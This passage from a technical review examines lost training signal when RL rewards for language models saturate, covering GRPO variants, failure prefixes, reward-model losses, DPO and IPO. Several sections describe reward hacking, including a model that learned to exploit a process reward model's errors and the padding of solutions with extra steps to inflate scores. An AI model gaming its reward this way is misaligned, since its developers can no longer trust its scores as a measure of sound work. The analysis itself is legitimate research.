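| 2,898 MATH problems solved 120 times or fewer | 41.7% |
| 2,147 other problems, solved about half the time | 44.0% |

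The difference between 40.7% and 44.0% fits the theory well, but the content of the problems may explain some of it. The last set came from a different, harder collection, and the unsaturated MATH problems helped much less. The saturated set also still provided some training signal, since between about 12% and 59% of its groups would have been mixed at the success rates Kim and colleagues measured.

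A model can still learn from a collection of problems on which its average score is already high. *Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on MATH, with its extended reasoning mode turned off. The model started at 82.5% accuracy on MATH, close to the 82.6% that Kim and colleagues' model scored on its training problems. Yet its score on the harder 2024 AIME competition rose from 24.2% to 32.5%, while Kim and colleagues' model made no progress there. The average doesn't show how many problems the model still solves only some of the time, and a model that has had little training in reasoning may have more to gain from each of them.

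### What the lost signal costs

If a share s of problems gives no signal, a program has to sample 1 / (1 − s) times as many to keep the number of useful problems in a batch constant. That is about 1.7 times as many at the 42% in *Selective Rollout*, 2.4 times in Yu and colleagues' run, and five times for the tool-calling models.

How training time divides between writing rollouts and updating the model depends on the task. In one GRPO maths run described in *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026), writing the rollouts took 72.9% of the total time and updating the model took 12.7%. If 58.8% of that writing had been wasted, as in Yu and colleagues' run, the waste would have taken up about 43% of the total time. For the tool-calling models, updating took three to five times as long as writing the rollouts, so sampling extra problems adds relatively little time, but putting groups with zero advantage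 through the update adds a lot.

If the program doesn't sample extra problems, the batch still produces an update, but fewer problems determine its direction, so the update is noisier. It may also be smaller, because groups whose answers all received the same reward add zeros to the average.

These measurements come mostly from models with a few billion parameters. Stronger models solve more of any fixed set of problems, so their rewards on it should saturate sooner, but their developers can also afford to collect harder problems.

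### Problems that the model never solves

Swapping p and 1 − p doesn't change the formulas above, so a problem the model solves 1% of the time gives a mixed group of eight as rarely as one it solves 99% of the time. For small p, the chance of a mixed group is roughly G · p, so doubling the number of rollouts nearly doubles it.

All-wrong groups can be very common. They made up more than 35% of the groups in Zhang and colleagues' training runs. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports the share of problems on which every rollout failed, measured before and after one pass through the training data. On MATH, the share fell from 45.6% to 39.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 41.7% to 39.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model. On a harder collection, it was still above 77% for both models after training.

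When all the answers in a group are right, the model mainly loses computing time, but when all are wrong, it also fails to learn something new. Agrawal and colleagues call the all-right case "mostly harmless", which may be too generous, since Kim and colleagues got useful training from saturated problems by starting the model partway through its rare failures. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats the all-wrong case as more important because the model has no successful answer to learn from.

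Zhang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of all-wrong problems and relative test performance, across checkpoints from two versions of GRPO. This doesn't show that the missing signal lowered performance, because a weaker model will fail more problems anyway.

A lack of mixed groups isn't the only reason models learn hard problems slowly. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, the slowly improving problems gave a signal on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for problems the model learned. But 22% of the slow problems gave a signal on at least as many steps as the average learned problem, and the model still made little progress on them.

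### The pull towards the reference model

Many versions of GRPO also include a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before this training. When every advantage is zero, the penalty is the only part of the objective that still affects the weights, and it pulls the model back towards the reference. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that the penalty dominated the updates on MATH problems whose rewards didn't vary.

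Agrawal and colleagues warn that this can make a model drift or even unlearn on hard problems. On solved problems, the effect should partly correct itself. If the penalty makes the model less reliable, wrong answers reappear, some groups again contain both right and wrong answers, and the reward counteracts the penalty. On a problem that the model always fails, no correct answer appears, so the reward can't counteract the penalty. The effect depends on the penalty's weight and is zero at the start, when the model and the reference are the same. In versions of GRPO without the penalty, a group whose answers all get the same reward has no effect.

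### Lucky answers and careless reasoning

A right-or-wrong reward gives a correct solution a score of 1 whether the method was sound or lucky, much as a win in Go counts the same with or without slack moves. This could lead a model to reason carelessly, but a lucky method normally fails more often than a sound one and so receives less reward on average.

Suppose a sound method solves a problem 99.5% of the time, a shortcut solves it 98% of the time, and the model uses each in half of its rollouts. About 90% of groups of eight rollouts are then all correct and favour neither method. In the remaining groups, four out of five failures come from the shortcut, so training still favours the sound method, but slowly. If the shortcut worked only half the time, the expected push towards the sound method would be 33 times as strong, ignoring the division by the standard deviation. If the shortcut worked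 on every training problem and failed only on new ones, training would not push the model towards the sound method.

Solutions with correct answers sometimes contain faulty reasoning. Yu and colleagues had a language model divide the solutions to 500 MATH problems into steps and judge each step without seeing whether the final answer was right. It judged 6.6% of the steps wrong in solutions with correct answers, and 51.5% of the steps right in solutions with wrong answers. When a group contains both correct and wrong answers, GRPO reinforces the faulty steps in the correct solutions and discourages the sound steps in the wrong ones. When every answer in the group is correct, it leaves the faulty steps as they are. The judge may have misjudged some steps, and the test doesn't compare models before and after saturation.

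The clearest harm from lucky answers comes from problems that are too hard. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes training a model on one problem at a time, using ten easy, ten medium and ten hard problems. The model had failed each hard problem in all eight initial attempts. Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved its accuracy on other problems. Training on a hard one sometimes helped, but often made the model much worse, sometimes worse than before training.

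When the researchers looked at what the model had learned from the harmful problems, they found a rollout that answered a geometry problem with "40" and no reasoning. It earned the full reward because the answer was correct. When one rollout out of eight is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, compared with +0.38 for each success when seven are correct. A lucky guess on a hard problem can therefore cause a large update. Such guessing resembles the reckless play of a losing Go program more than the slack play of a winning one.

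The evidence for a similar effect on easy problems is weaker. The same researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features people can try to interpret. Training on easy problems strengthened features linked to direct answers and simple calculation, and suppressed those linked to deliberate reasoning. This shift could be an early sign of careless reasoning, or a sensible response to easy problems, since accuracy mostly held up.

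Liang and colleagues argue that saturated problems make a model's solutions more alike and stop it from exploring. In their GRPO run, entropy, which measures how varied the model's token choices are, stayed low, at about 0.20 to 0.25. The model's scores still rose, so low variety does not necessarily mean poor reasoning.

No published experiment seems to test whether saturation itself makes a model's correct solutions less sound. One way to test this would be to train one copy of a model on saturated problems and another on unsaturated problems of the same kind, then judge the individual steps in their correct answers the way Yu and colleagues did.

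## Ways to restore the training signal on solved problems

In Go, dynamic komi can make a lopsided game close again by changing the score needed to win. Maths problems have no winning margin to adjust, so researchers who train language models have to make the outcome uncertain another way. They can replace the solved problems, make the model fail at them more often, or change how training compares the answers.

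### Replacing solved problems

The simplest approach is to train only on groups that contain both right and wrong answers. DAPO, a variant of GRPO published in 2025, does this with dynamic sampling. After the model answers a batch of problems, DAPO discards every group whose answers all got the same reward, then samples more problems until the batch is full.

Discarding these groups loses no reward signal, because their advantages were zero. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, the program has already used compute to generate the answers. More compute is wasted as the model improves and more groups have uniform rewards.

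The discarded answers may also differ in ways the reward doesn't show. In an example from *EchoRL* (2026), a model solved a problem about a quartic polynomial four times. Three solutions expanded the polynomial by brute force, and the fourth used logarithmic derivatives to avoid the tedious algebra. All four were correct, so dynamic sampling would drop them, and training could not favour the better method.

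Zhang and colleagues propose a method called AERO (Adaptive Efficient Rollout Optimization), which divides the rollouts unevenly between problems. The budget averages 16 rollouts per problem:

1. The model answers each problem eight times.
2. If all eight answers are wrong, it tries again, two answers at a time, until it gets one right or the shared budget runs out.
3. If some answers are correct but fewer than half, training keeps those and an equal number of wrong ones.
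4. If all the answers have the same reward, training keeps four of them and adjusts the baseline so that their advantages are not zero.

The table compares AERO with GRPO and DAPO, all given the same rollout budget. It lists the average accuracy over eight attempts per problem and the time for one training step.

| Model and task | GRPO | DAPO | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, maths | 34.0%, 34.3 min | 34.1%, 26.1 min | 34.5%, 19.1 min |
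| 7 billion parameters, maths | 46.9%, 21.5 min | 47.5%, 15.8 min | 48.0%, 10.8 min |
| 7 billion parameters, code | 23.8%, 11.7 min | 25.2%, 7.8 min | 26.4%, 7.0 min |

AERO's gain over GRPO is statistically clear only for code. In maths, it could be due to chance with the smaller model (p = 0.28) and is borderline with the larger one (p = 0.05). The main benefit is speed, since AERO needed about half the total compute. Halving GRPO's rollouts saved a similar amount of compute with the smaller model but lowered the model's maths score to 32.1%.

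AERO saved compute only in the model update, because all three methods used the same amount to write answers. The time saved varies by task. In the maths run described earlier, where updating the model took only 12.7% of the time, a similar saving would shorten training by about 8%. AERO also does little for solved problems, since its extra rollouts go to problems that the model keeps failing.

DAPO is the only one of the main methods in this section that outside groups have tested, with modest results. In the comparison above, it improved maths accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, although the fixed budget may have limited how much it could resample. Agrawal and colleagues trained another 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO and with GRPO, which averaged 24.6% and 24.8% respectively over six maths benchmarks. DAPO also changes GRPO's limits on update size, so neither test isolates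 the effect of dynamic sampling. No outside group seems to have reproduced the gains reported for the other methods below.

### Starting from a partial wrong answer

Kim and colleagues keep the solved problems and make them harder. They take one of the model's rare wrong answers, cut it off partway through, and have the model continue from there. This is failure-prefix conditioning, and it works as follows:

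1. The model answers each problem 128 times. If between 121 and 127 of the answers are correct, the researchers pick one of the wrong ones.
2. They cut the wrong answer off at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length, which gives nine prefixes.
3. The model completes each prefix 32 times.
4. The researchers keep the prefix from which the model reaches the correct answer closest to half the time.
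5. They train the model with a version of GRPO on the problem plus this prefix, using 16 rollouts per group.

Suppose a wrong answer contains an algebra slip a third of the way through. If the prefix ends just after the slip, the model has to correct it to get the reward. Training treats the prefix as part of the question, so it changes only the probabilities of what the model writes after the prefix.

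When a model solves a problem 98% of the time, only 28% of groups of 16 attempts contain both successes and failures. Almost every group contains both if the attempts start from a prefix with a 50% success rate.

The model was the 1.5-billion-parameter one from the earlier saturation test, which averaged 40.6% on five maths benchmarks before this training.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
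| 2,147 saturated problems, from the start | 40.7% |
| The same problems, from failure prefixes | 44.5% |
| 2,147 other problems, solved about half the time | 44.0% |
| Failure prefixes and 2,898 unsaturated problems | 42.3% |
| Failure prefixes, then a second round with new ones | 45.0% |

The first two rows use the same problems and differ only in the starting point, so they are strong evidence that a model can still learn from solved problems. The prefixes also worked about as well as new problems of medium difficulty. The half-point difference between them disappeared when Kim and colleagues let the model write longer answers to the medium problems, which raised the medium-problem score to 44.4%.

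The exact success rate mattered little. Prefixes with success rates near 25% and 75% gave 44.2% and 43.9%, respectively. Cutting every wrong answer in half, without measuring success rates, gave 44.3%.

The researchers then tested whether the model had learned to recover from mistakes by giving each model the first 30% of one of its own wrong answers on 131 test problems. The starting model's accuracy fell from 50.3% to 38.3%, while that of the model trained on failure prefixes fell only from 53.4% to 46.9%. The model trained on medium problems lost the most, 16.9 percentage points, so better overall accuracy doesn't by itself improve recovery.

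Training on failure prefixes also made the model benefit less from a correct start. When given the first 30% of a correct answer, the starting model gained 20.0 percentage points, while the trained model gained only 12.1. The trained model had probably become too ready to abandon a good start. Every prefix in its training came from an answer that ended up wrong, so doubting the earlier steps usually helped.

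Preparing the data also takes a lot of compute. Finding the failures took 3.32 billion tokens, and choosing the prefixes took another 1.94 billion. The score peaked after 600 training steps. If the stated batch size of 160 counts individual rollouts, those steps used at most 0.77 billion tokens, so preparation took several times as many tokens as training.

Kim and colleagues show that stopping work on a problem as soon as the model fails it reduces the tokens needed to find failures to 0.64 billion. Cutting the answers at a fixed point eliminates the tokens spent choosing where to cut. But finding a failure takes more rollouts as the model improves, with an average of 1,000 at a 99.9% success rate. The method already left out the 2,455 problems that the model solved in all 128 attempts.

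It is also unclear how to combine failure prefixes with ordinary training, which most developers would want to do. Adding the unsaturated problems to the failure-prefix data lowered the score from 44.5% to 42.3%, even though those problems helped when used alone. The researchers suggest that many of them may have become saturated during training and diluted the signal. The experiments cover only maths and one small model.

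### Forcing variety within a group

Liang and colleagues change how the model samples tokens, while keeping the problem and its starting point the same. Their method, Constrained Uniform Top-K Sampling (CUTS), samples the first five tokens of each answer normally. For each later token, it takes the five most probable candidates, removes any with a probability below 3%, and chooses among the rest with equal probability.

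If the model assigns probabilities of 88%, 8% and 4% to three possible tokens, ordinary sampling picks the third token one time in 25, while CUTS picks it one time in three. When only one token has a probability above 3%, CUTS always chooses it, so predictable parts of the answer stay coherent.

Each group of 16 contains eight ordinary rollouts and eight CUTS rollouts, and GRPO calculates advantages over all 16. If all eight ordinary answers and six of the CUTS answers are correct, the correct answers get an advantage of +0.38 and the two wrong ones get −2.65. Without CUTS, all 16 answers would probably have been correct, and the group would have given no training signal.

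With a right-or-wrong reward, the contrast between the two kinds of rollout can't restore the signal when every answer is correct, because all the advantages are still zero. Liang and colleagues also claim that it does, but they assume in their derivation for easy problems that some of the CUTS answers fail.

They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with its extended reasoning mode off, on MATH and separately on a harder collection of problems.

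| Training | MATH test | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on MATH | 86.4% | 32.5% | 26.6% |
| GRPO with CUTS on MATH | 90.8% | 46.0% | 41.7% |
| GRPO on harder problems | 92.6% | 65.6% | 54.1% |
| GRPO with CUTS on harder problems | 93.8% | 67.5% | 56.0% |

CUTS improved the AIME 2025 score by 15.1 percentage points after training on MATH but by only 1.9 after training on the harder problems. This fits the idea that CUTS helps by restoring a missing signal. But ordinary GRPO on the harder problems still did much better than CUTS on MATH, so CUTS does not replace harder problems when a developer can get them. CUTS also helped the 1.7-billion-parameter model less, raising its AIME 2025 score after training on MATH from 22.8% to 28.1%.

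Part of the improvement may come from bringing out an ability the model already had. With its extended reasoning mode on, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 42.1% on AIME 2025, about the same as the CUTS-trained model with the mode off. During CUTS training, the average answer also grew to a peak of more than 1,800 tokens, compared with about 1,200 under ordinary GRPO. The model may have learned to reason at length even with the mode off. If so, CUTS should help less on a model that already reasons at length, such as the one used for failure prefixes.

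Restored advantages are also an incomplete explanation. In the example above, the advantages of the ordinary answers add up to +3.0 and those of the CUTS answers to −3.0, so the update favours the ordinary answers overall. This should make the model's choice of tokens less varied, but it became more varied during training. One possible reason is that CUTS picks the 4% token about eight times as often as the model would, and the update doesn't correct for this. Successful answers then reinforce rare tokens more often than they otherwise would.

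Liang and colleagues compare CUTS only with ordinary GRPO. A useful control would be to sample half of each group at a higher temperature, which is a more common way to increase variety. They also tested other settings for CUTS, and allowing tokens with probabilities as low as 1% reduced the AIME 2025 score to 35.0%, still well above GRPO's. CUTS doesn't need extra rollouts, but its answers are 50% longer, which increases the compute needed for training.

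### Changing the baseline

A baseline from outside the group makes the advantages in a uniform group non-zero. Chang and colleagues do this with BV-Blend, which sorts problems into clusters of similar ones and keeps a running average of the rewards in each cluster. The new baseline is

baseline = w · (cluster average) + (1 − w) · (group average)

The weight w is larger when the cluster's average is more reliable. BV-Blend mixes the variances in the same way and divides by the square root of the result.

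Suppose w is 0.8 and the model usually solves 70% of the problems in a cluster. If all eight answers to a problem are correct, the baseline is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76. The blended standard deviation is about 0.41, so every answer gets an advantage of +0.59. AERO adjusts uniform groups in a similar way, estimating the success rate as (correct answers + 1) / (answers + 2), which gives 0.9 when all eight answers are correct.

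These advantages are no longer zero, but they contain little information about a solved problem, because nearly every answer the model could write is correct and the update pushes upward on all of their probabilities at once.

We can work out how much of this update is useful. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p. Let C be the average gradient of log-probability over correct answers, and W the same average over wrong ones. The probabilities of all the answers must still add up to 1, so

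p · C + (1 − p) · W = 0

The useful direction, called D in the previous section, is C − W. Substituting for W gives

C = (1 − p) · D

At p = 0.99, reinforcing the correct answers therefore moves the model, on average, by only 0.01D per unit of advantage. Most of the update is noise from which eight answers the model happened to write. The same argument applies to problems the model almost never solves.

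AERO's results are consistent with this. When Zhang and colleagues added only the adjusted baseline to GRPO, the gradients became about 1.5 times as large, but the average maths score rose only from 31.8% to 32.2%.

BV-Blend did much better. Chang and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter maths model on 45,000 problems, and the model averaged 51.7% over six maths scores, compared with 45.5% for their own GRPO run. Giving the cluster average a fixed weight of one half lowered the score to 43.7%, so the reliability weighting matters. The method should need little extra compute, since it only assigns problems to clusters and updates some averages.

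With BV-Blend, accuracy improved most on hard problems, so the gain probably doesn't come from solved ones. BV-Blend also changes the advantages in groups with both right and wrong answers, which may make the updates from those groups steadier. Chang and colleagues report that more groups had a usable signal with BV-Blend, but they count a group as usable whenever its blended standard deviation is above zero, however little the model could learn from its answers.

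This score can't be compared directly with AERO's 48.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model, because the two teams trained on different subsets of the same large problem collection and averaged scores over different tests.

### Rewarding some correct answers more than others

A finer reward could rank correct answers against each other, as KataGo's small reward for score margin does for winning moves. The difficulty is choosing a measure that identifies better answers.

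Even a small bonus for short answers, which are easy to identify, can restore the training signal on solved problems. This is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, plus 0.01 if it is short. If all eight answers in a group are correct and four are short, the standard deviation is only 0.005. The short answers get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, the same advantages that right and wrong answers get in an evenly split group.

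This can train the model to prefer less accurate methods, even when the bonus is small. In the earlier example, a sound method works 99.5% of the time and a shortcut works 98%. If only the shortcut's answers are short enough for the bonus, the push towards the shortcut is about 40 times as strong as the push towards the sound method. Without the division, training favours the sound method, because its extra 1.5 percentage points of accuracy are worth 0.015 in reward, more than the bonus of 0.01.

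*EchoRL* uses the model's uncertainty instead of length. Among the correct rollouts for a problem, it finds the reasoning step where the model's next-token predictions were most uncertain. It then trains the model to repeat that step and everything before it in the same rollout. In one test, removing the most uncertain steps from solutions reduced accuracy much faster than removing random steps, which suggests such steps are often important.

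However, a model may also be uncertain because it is guessing, and a lucky guess and a clever idea can lead to the same correct answer. In tests on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the method's largest gains were 5.61% on benchmarks similar to the training data and 5.04% on others. It used about as much compute as common alternatives, or less.

Another option is to score each reasoning step with a process reward model, a network trained to judge whether steps are sound. The model being trained can learn to exploit this network's mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to maximise the product of its step scores instead of the number of correct answers. It averaged 10.0% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 24.8% for GRPO. In one comparison, the answers scored an average of 0.51 on the process reward model used in training but 0.03 on a different one,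 and 1.7% of them were correct. The gap was much smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 40.9%, compared with 42.0% for GRPO.

Agrawal and colleagues' method, VeriGate, uses the step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong. In mixed groups, it uses only the checker's right-or-wrong reward. With this restriction, the smaller model averaged 27.8% and the larger one 43.6%, about 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points higher than with GRPO. The gains of 20% and 12% that they report are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark, which give a lot of weight to benchmarks with low scores. For example, the larger model's improvement from 6.67% to 10% on AIME 2024 counts as a gain of about 50%, though it amounts to one more problem out of 30.

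Most of the benefit for the smaller model seems to come from restricting when the step scores apply. Without the restriction, VeriGate averaged only 21.7%. Adding the restriction to the simple product of step scores raised its average from 10.0% to 26.7%, close to the full method's average.

VeriGate also computes each step's advantage by adding its score to those of all later steps, then comparing the totals across the group. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the totals for a problem equally doesn't change the advantages. This prevents one kind of exploitation, but a model can still raise its totals by padding a solution with extra steps. Ten mediocre steps scoring 0.5 each give the first step a total of 5, while four perfect steps scoring 1 each give it only 4.

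VeriGate skips groups in which every answer is correct, so it doesn't restore the signal on solved problems. Extending the method to these groups could favour sound reasoning over lucky answers. The process reward model's step scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH problems but much less well on harder ones, so they may be most reliable where the model being trained already succeeds. But as that model solved more problems, more of the training signal would come from the process reward model, creating more opportunities to exploit it.

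### Hints for problems the model always fails

Hints, the opposite of failure prefixes, are for problems the model can't solve. Methods such as BREAD and POPE give the model part of a correct solution so that some of its rollouts succeed. According to Kim and colleagues, the improvements carry over to problems without hints.

Other methods show the model complete solutions. LUFFY, for example, adds solutions from another model to the training data. In the comparison by Chang and colleagues, it averaged 50.1% across the same six maths scores, between GRPO's 45.5% and BV-Blend's 51.7%. Such methods need a correct solution from somewhere else, whereas a model can produce its own failure prefixes as long as it still makes mistakes.

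## Reward models: preference losses that flatten and rewards bounded on purpose

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for tasks that a program can't grade as it would a maths answer, such as writing a tactful letter or a clear explanation. They first train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

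Saturation can occur while the reward model is being trained, which limits how much its scores reflect differences in quality. It can also occur when the language model is trained on those scores. A flat reward then gives the language model little to learn from, but can also stop it from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each pair, a person or another language model has picked the better answer. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability of picking the first answer as

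p = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. This is the curve SAI uses to turn a lead into a chance of winning, with the steepness set to 1. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the default for reward models trained on pairs.

Now let d be the score gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one. The loss for the pair is

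loss = −log σ(d) = log(1 + exp(−d))

The derivative of the loss with respect to d is −exp(−d) / (1 + exp(−d)), which equals −(1 − σ(d)). The size of the gradient is therefore 1 − σ(d), the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice.

| Score gap d | Probability of the right choice | Loss | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11.9% | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.119 |
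| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

A pair with a gap of 5 therefore has about a 75th of the influence of a pair with equal scores. This loss flattens only when the model ranks the pair correctly, whereas a win probability flattens at both ends. If the model gets a pair badly wrong, the correction is close to full strength.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this "a form of implicit hard-example mining", because training concentrates on the pairs the model has not yet separated. But it also gives wrong labels a lot of influence. When two scores differ by 5, one wrong label narrows the gap about as strongly as 150 correct labels widen it.

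### What a plain label leaves out

A rater may prefer a correct answer both to a dangerously wrong one and to the same answer with one typo. Both pairs get the same label, and they have the same loss if the reward model gives them the same score gap. The label shows which answer the rater preferred but not how strongly, much as the result of a Go game shows the winner but not the margin.

When raters disagree, their votes provide some extra information. If a share q of them prefers the first answer, the average loss is lowest where σ(d) = q, so the best gap is

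d = log(q / (1 − q))

The reward gap between two answers is 0.41 when 60% of people prefer the same one, 2.20 when 90% do and 4.60 when 99% do. The gap measures how consistently people prefer an answer, not how much better it is. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, so a typo can produce as large a gap as a dangerous error.

Some datasets record the strength of each preference, for example with a rating from 1 to 5 for each answer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers most often reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that ignoring the distance between answers can lead to overfitting, particularly when the labels are noisy.

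### A loss that never reaches zero

If every rater agrees, q is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. No finite gap minimizes it, so training always pushes the gap wider.

The shrinking gradient slows the growth of the score gap d. In a simple case where d starts at zero and each update changes it in proportion to the gradient, reaching a gap of 10 takes about 145 times as long as reaching a gap of 5. Saturation is useful here because it keeps the scores from growing quickly on pairs the model already ranks correctly. But a real network uses the same weights for every pair, so updates from other pairs can also widen the gap. The network can also lower the loss by memorising individual answers.

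*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports signs of memorisation. The training loss dropped sharply after each pass through the data, and longer runs scored substantially worse on held-out pairs. The researchers trained for three passes.

Soft labels replace the certain label with a probability q, which gives the loss a finite target. The gradient then has size |q − σ(d)|, and once the score gap d exceeds log(q / (1 − q)), training narrows it. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work that used collected preference probabilities as soft labels.

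Label smoothing is a cruder version that uses the same probability for every pair. When q is 0.95, the target gap is 2.94 whether the preferred answer is slightly or much better. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) notes that smoothing weakens the updates uniformly, whereas margin methods use outside information about each pair.

### Margin terms

In 2023, Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used raters' strength of preference to set a margin, m, for each pair. The loss becomes

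loss = −log σ(d − m)

Adding a margin to the loss works like dynamic komi in Go. The textbook gives the example of a preferred answer rated 5 and a rejected one rated 2, for a margin of 3. With that margin, a reward gap of 5 gives a gradient of 0.119 instead of 0.007, so the pair still has a noticeable effect on training. The loss still saturates, but the flat part starts three points later. *APLOT* (2025) notes that the update vanishes once the gap is well past the margin.

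*Llama 2* reports that the margin improved accuracy on pairs whose answers clearly differed in quality, and that a larger margin improved it further. The margin also pushed scores towards the extremes, splitting answers into a high group and a low group. This split may separate good answers from bad ones while leaving little difference between the scores of two good ones. According to the textbook, Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished with scale.

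Another method multiplies the loss by the margin instead of subtracting the margin from the gap. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes weights of 1, 3 and 10 for answers of the same, adjacent and distant quality levels. With a weight of 10, the gradient at a gap of 5 rises only to 0.067. But if the model ranks the pair wrongly, with a gap of −2, the weight raises the gradient from 0.88 to 8.8, while subtracting a margin of 3 raises it only to 0.99. Compared with subtracting a margin, weighting therefore does more to correct serious mistakes and less to separate answers that the model already ranks correctly.

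*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) tested margins and soft labels on pairs with strong preferences. Training loss on these pairs fell faster than on the rest, while validation loss rose, a sign of overfitting. Margins alone helped only slightly. Soft labels kept the training loss from falling too quickly, and combining the two worked best. This makes sense because a margin pushes for a larger gap between the two responses' rewards, while a soft label limits that gap.

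A reward model can also learn to predict ratings directly. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) combines the usual preference loss with squared error on graded scores, and proves that reducing the squared error also lowers a bound on how often the model misorders answers. This is similar to training KataGo to predict the score as well as the winner. Squared error has a definite target for each answer, so it doesn't flatten on well-separated pairs or push the gaps between answers ever wider. But it needs ratings that mean the same thing across raters, which are harder to collect than choices between two answers.

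### DPO and IPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), published in 2023, trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a reward model. It uses the change in the model's own preference between two answers, compared with a reference model:

h = log(P(preferred) / P(rejected)) − log(P_ref(preferred) / P_ref(rejected))

P is the probability the current model gives an answer, and P_ref is the probability the reference model gives it. DPO's loss is −log σ(τh), where a larger τ is meant to keep the model closer to the reference.

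Because this is the Bradley–Terry loss with τh as the score gap, it never reaches zero either. Suppose one answer always beats another in the data. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that DPO's ideal solution then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, however large τ is, so the pull towards the reference model disappears where the labels look certain.

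Labels can look certain by chance. If 80% of people would prefer one answer to another, three raters will all prefer it about 51% of the time. With only one label per pair, the labels always look unanimous.

Gheshlaghi Azar's team proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces the flattening curve with a fixed target:

loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

When τ is 0.1, the target for h is 5, so IPO stops once the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's is about 148 times its value under the reference model. At that point, DPO's gradient is still 76% of its starting size. It doesn't fall to its level at a Bradley–Terry gap of 5 until h reaches 50, when the probability ratio is about 5 × 10²¹ times its reference value.

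Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on a toy problem with three possible answers, a, b and c. The data had one comparison for each pair, with a beating both b and c, and b beating c. After 18,000 steps, DPO had converged on always choosing a, for every value of τ they tried. With a large τ, IPO stayed close to the reference, which chose all three equally often. This confirms the mathematics, but a language model has far more possible answers than comparisons, and the team left tests on language models for later work.

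*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can reach its fixed target and still leave a pair in the wrong order. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer 403 times the probability of the preferred one. With τ at 0.1, IPO reduces this ratio to 2.7 and then stops, with the rejected answer still more likely. Differences this large are easy to find in long texts. If one answer has 50 more tokens than another, and each extra token has a probability of one half, those tokens alone change the ratio by far more than IPO's target.

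IPO also controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that each probability can still move far from the reference. If both answers become a thousand times less likely, h doesn't change.

Researchers still cite the theoretical argument for IPO. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses IPO in one of its algorithms, on the grounds that DPO's implied reward has no upper limit and can overwhelm the pull towards the reference model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies IPO mathematically. This work does not establish whether IPO or DPO trains better language models.

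DPO did well in tests by Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Another language model, used as the judge, preferred DPO's answers to the starting model's about 74% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B and 77% with Qwen3-4B. But they trained with DPO on only 10–20% of one pass through the data, which gives the model little chance to overfit, so the tests don't show what would happen in a long run.

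Using a separate reward model gives RLHF some protection against infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that although only an infinite score gap would fit unanimous labels perfectly, reward models don't reach one in practice, partly because developers regularise them. The language model then trains on finite rewards, so the pull towards the reference model still has an effect.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

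Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. But a policy gradient also depends on how far apart the scores are.

Suppose one reward model gives four typical answers scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, while another gives them −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. Both rank the answers perfectly, but the second model's scores have 3,600 times the variance. The first model may have used most of its range on answers that the language model almost never writes.

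Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended the earlier theorem that gradients vanish when rewards hardly vary. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower limit proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average is over the training prompts, and the variance is over the language model's answers at the start of training. In the example, the lower limit would be about 15 times as high with the first reward model. The theorem also applies to progress in true quality, however accurate the reward model is. True quality can therefore improve more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a much less accurate one.

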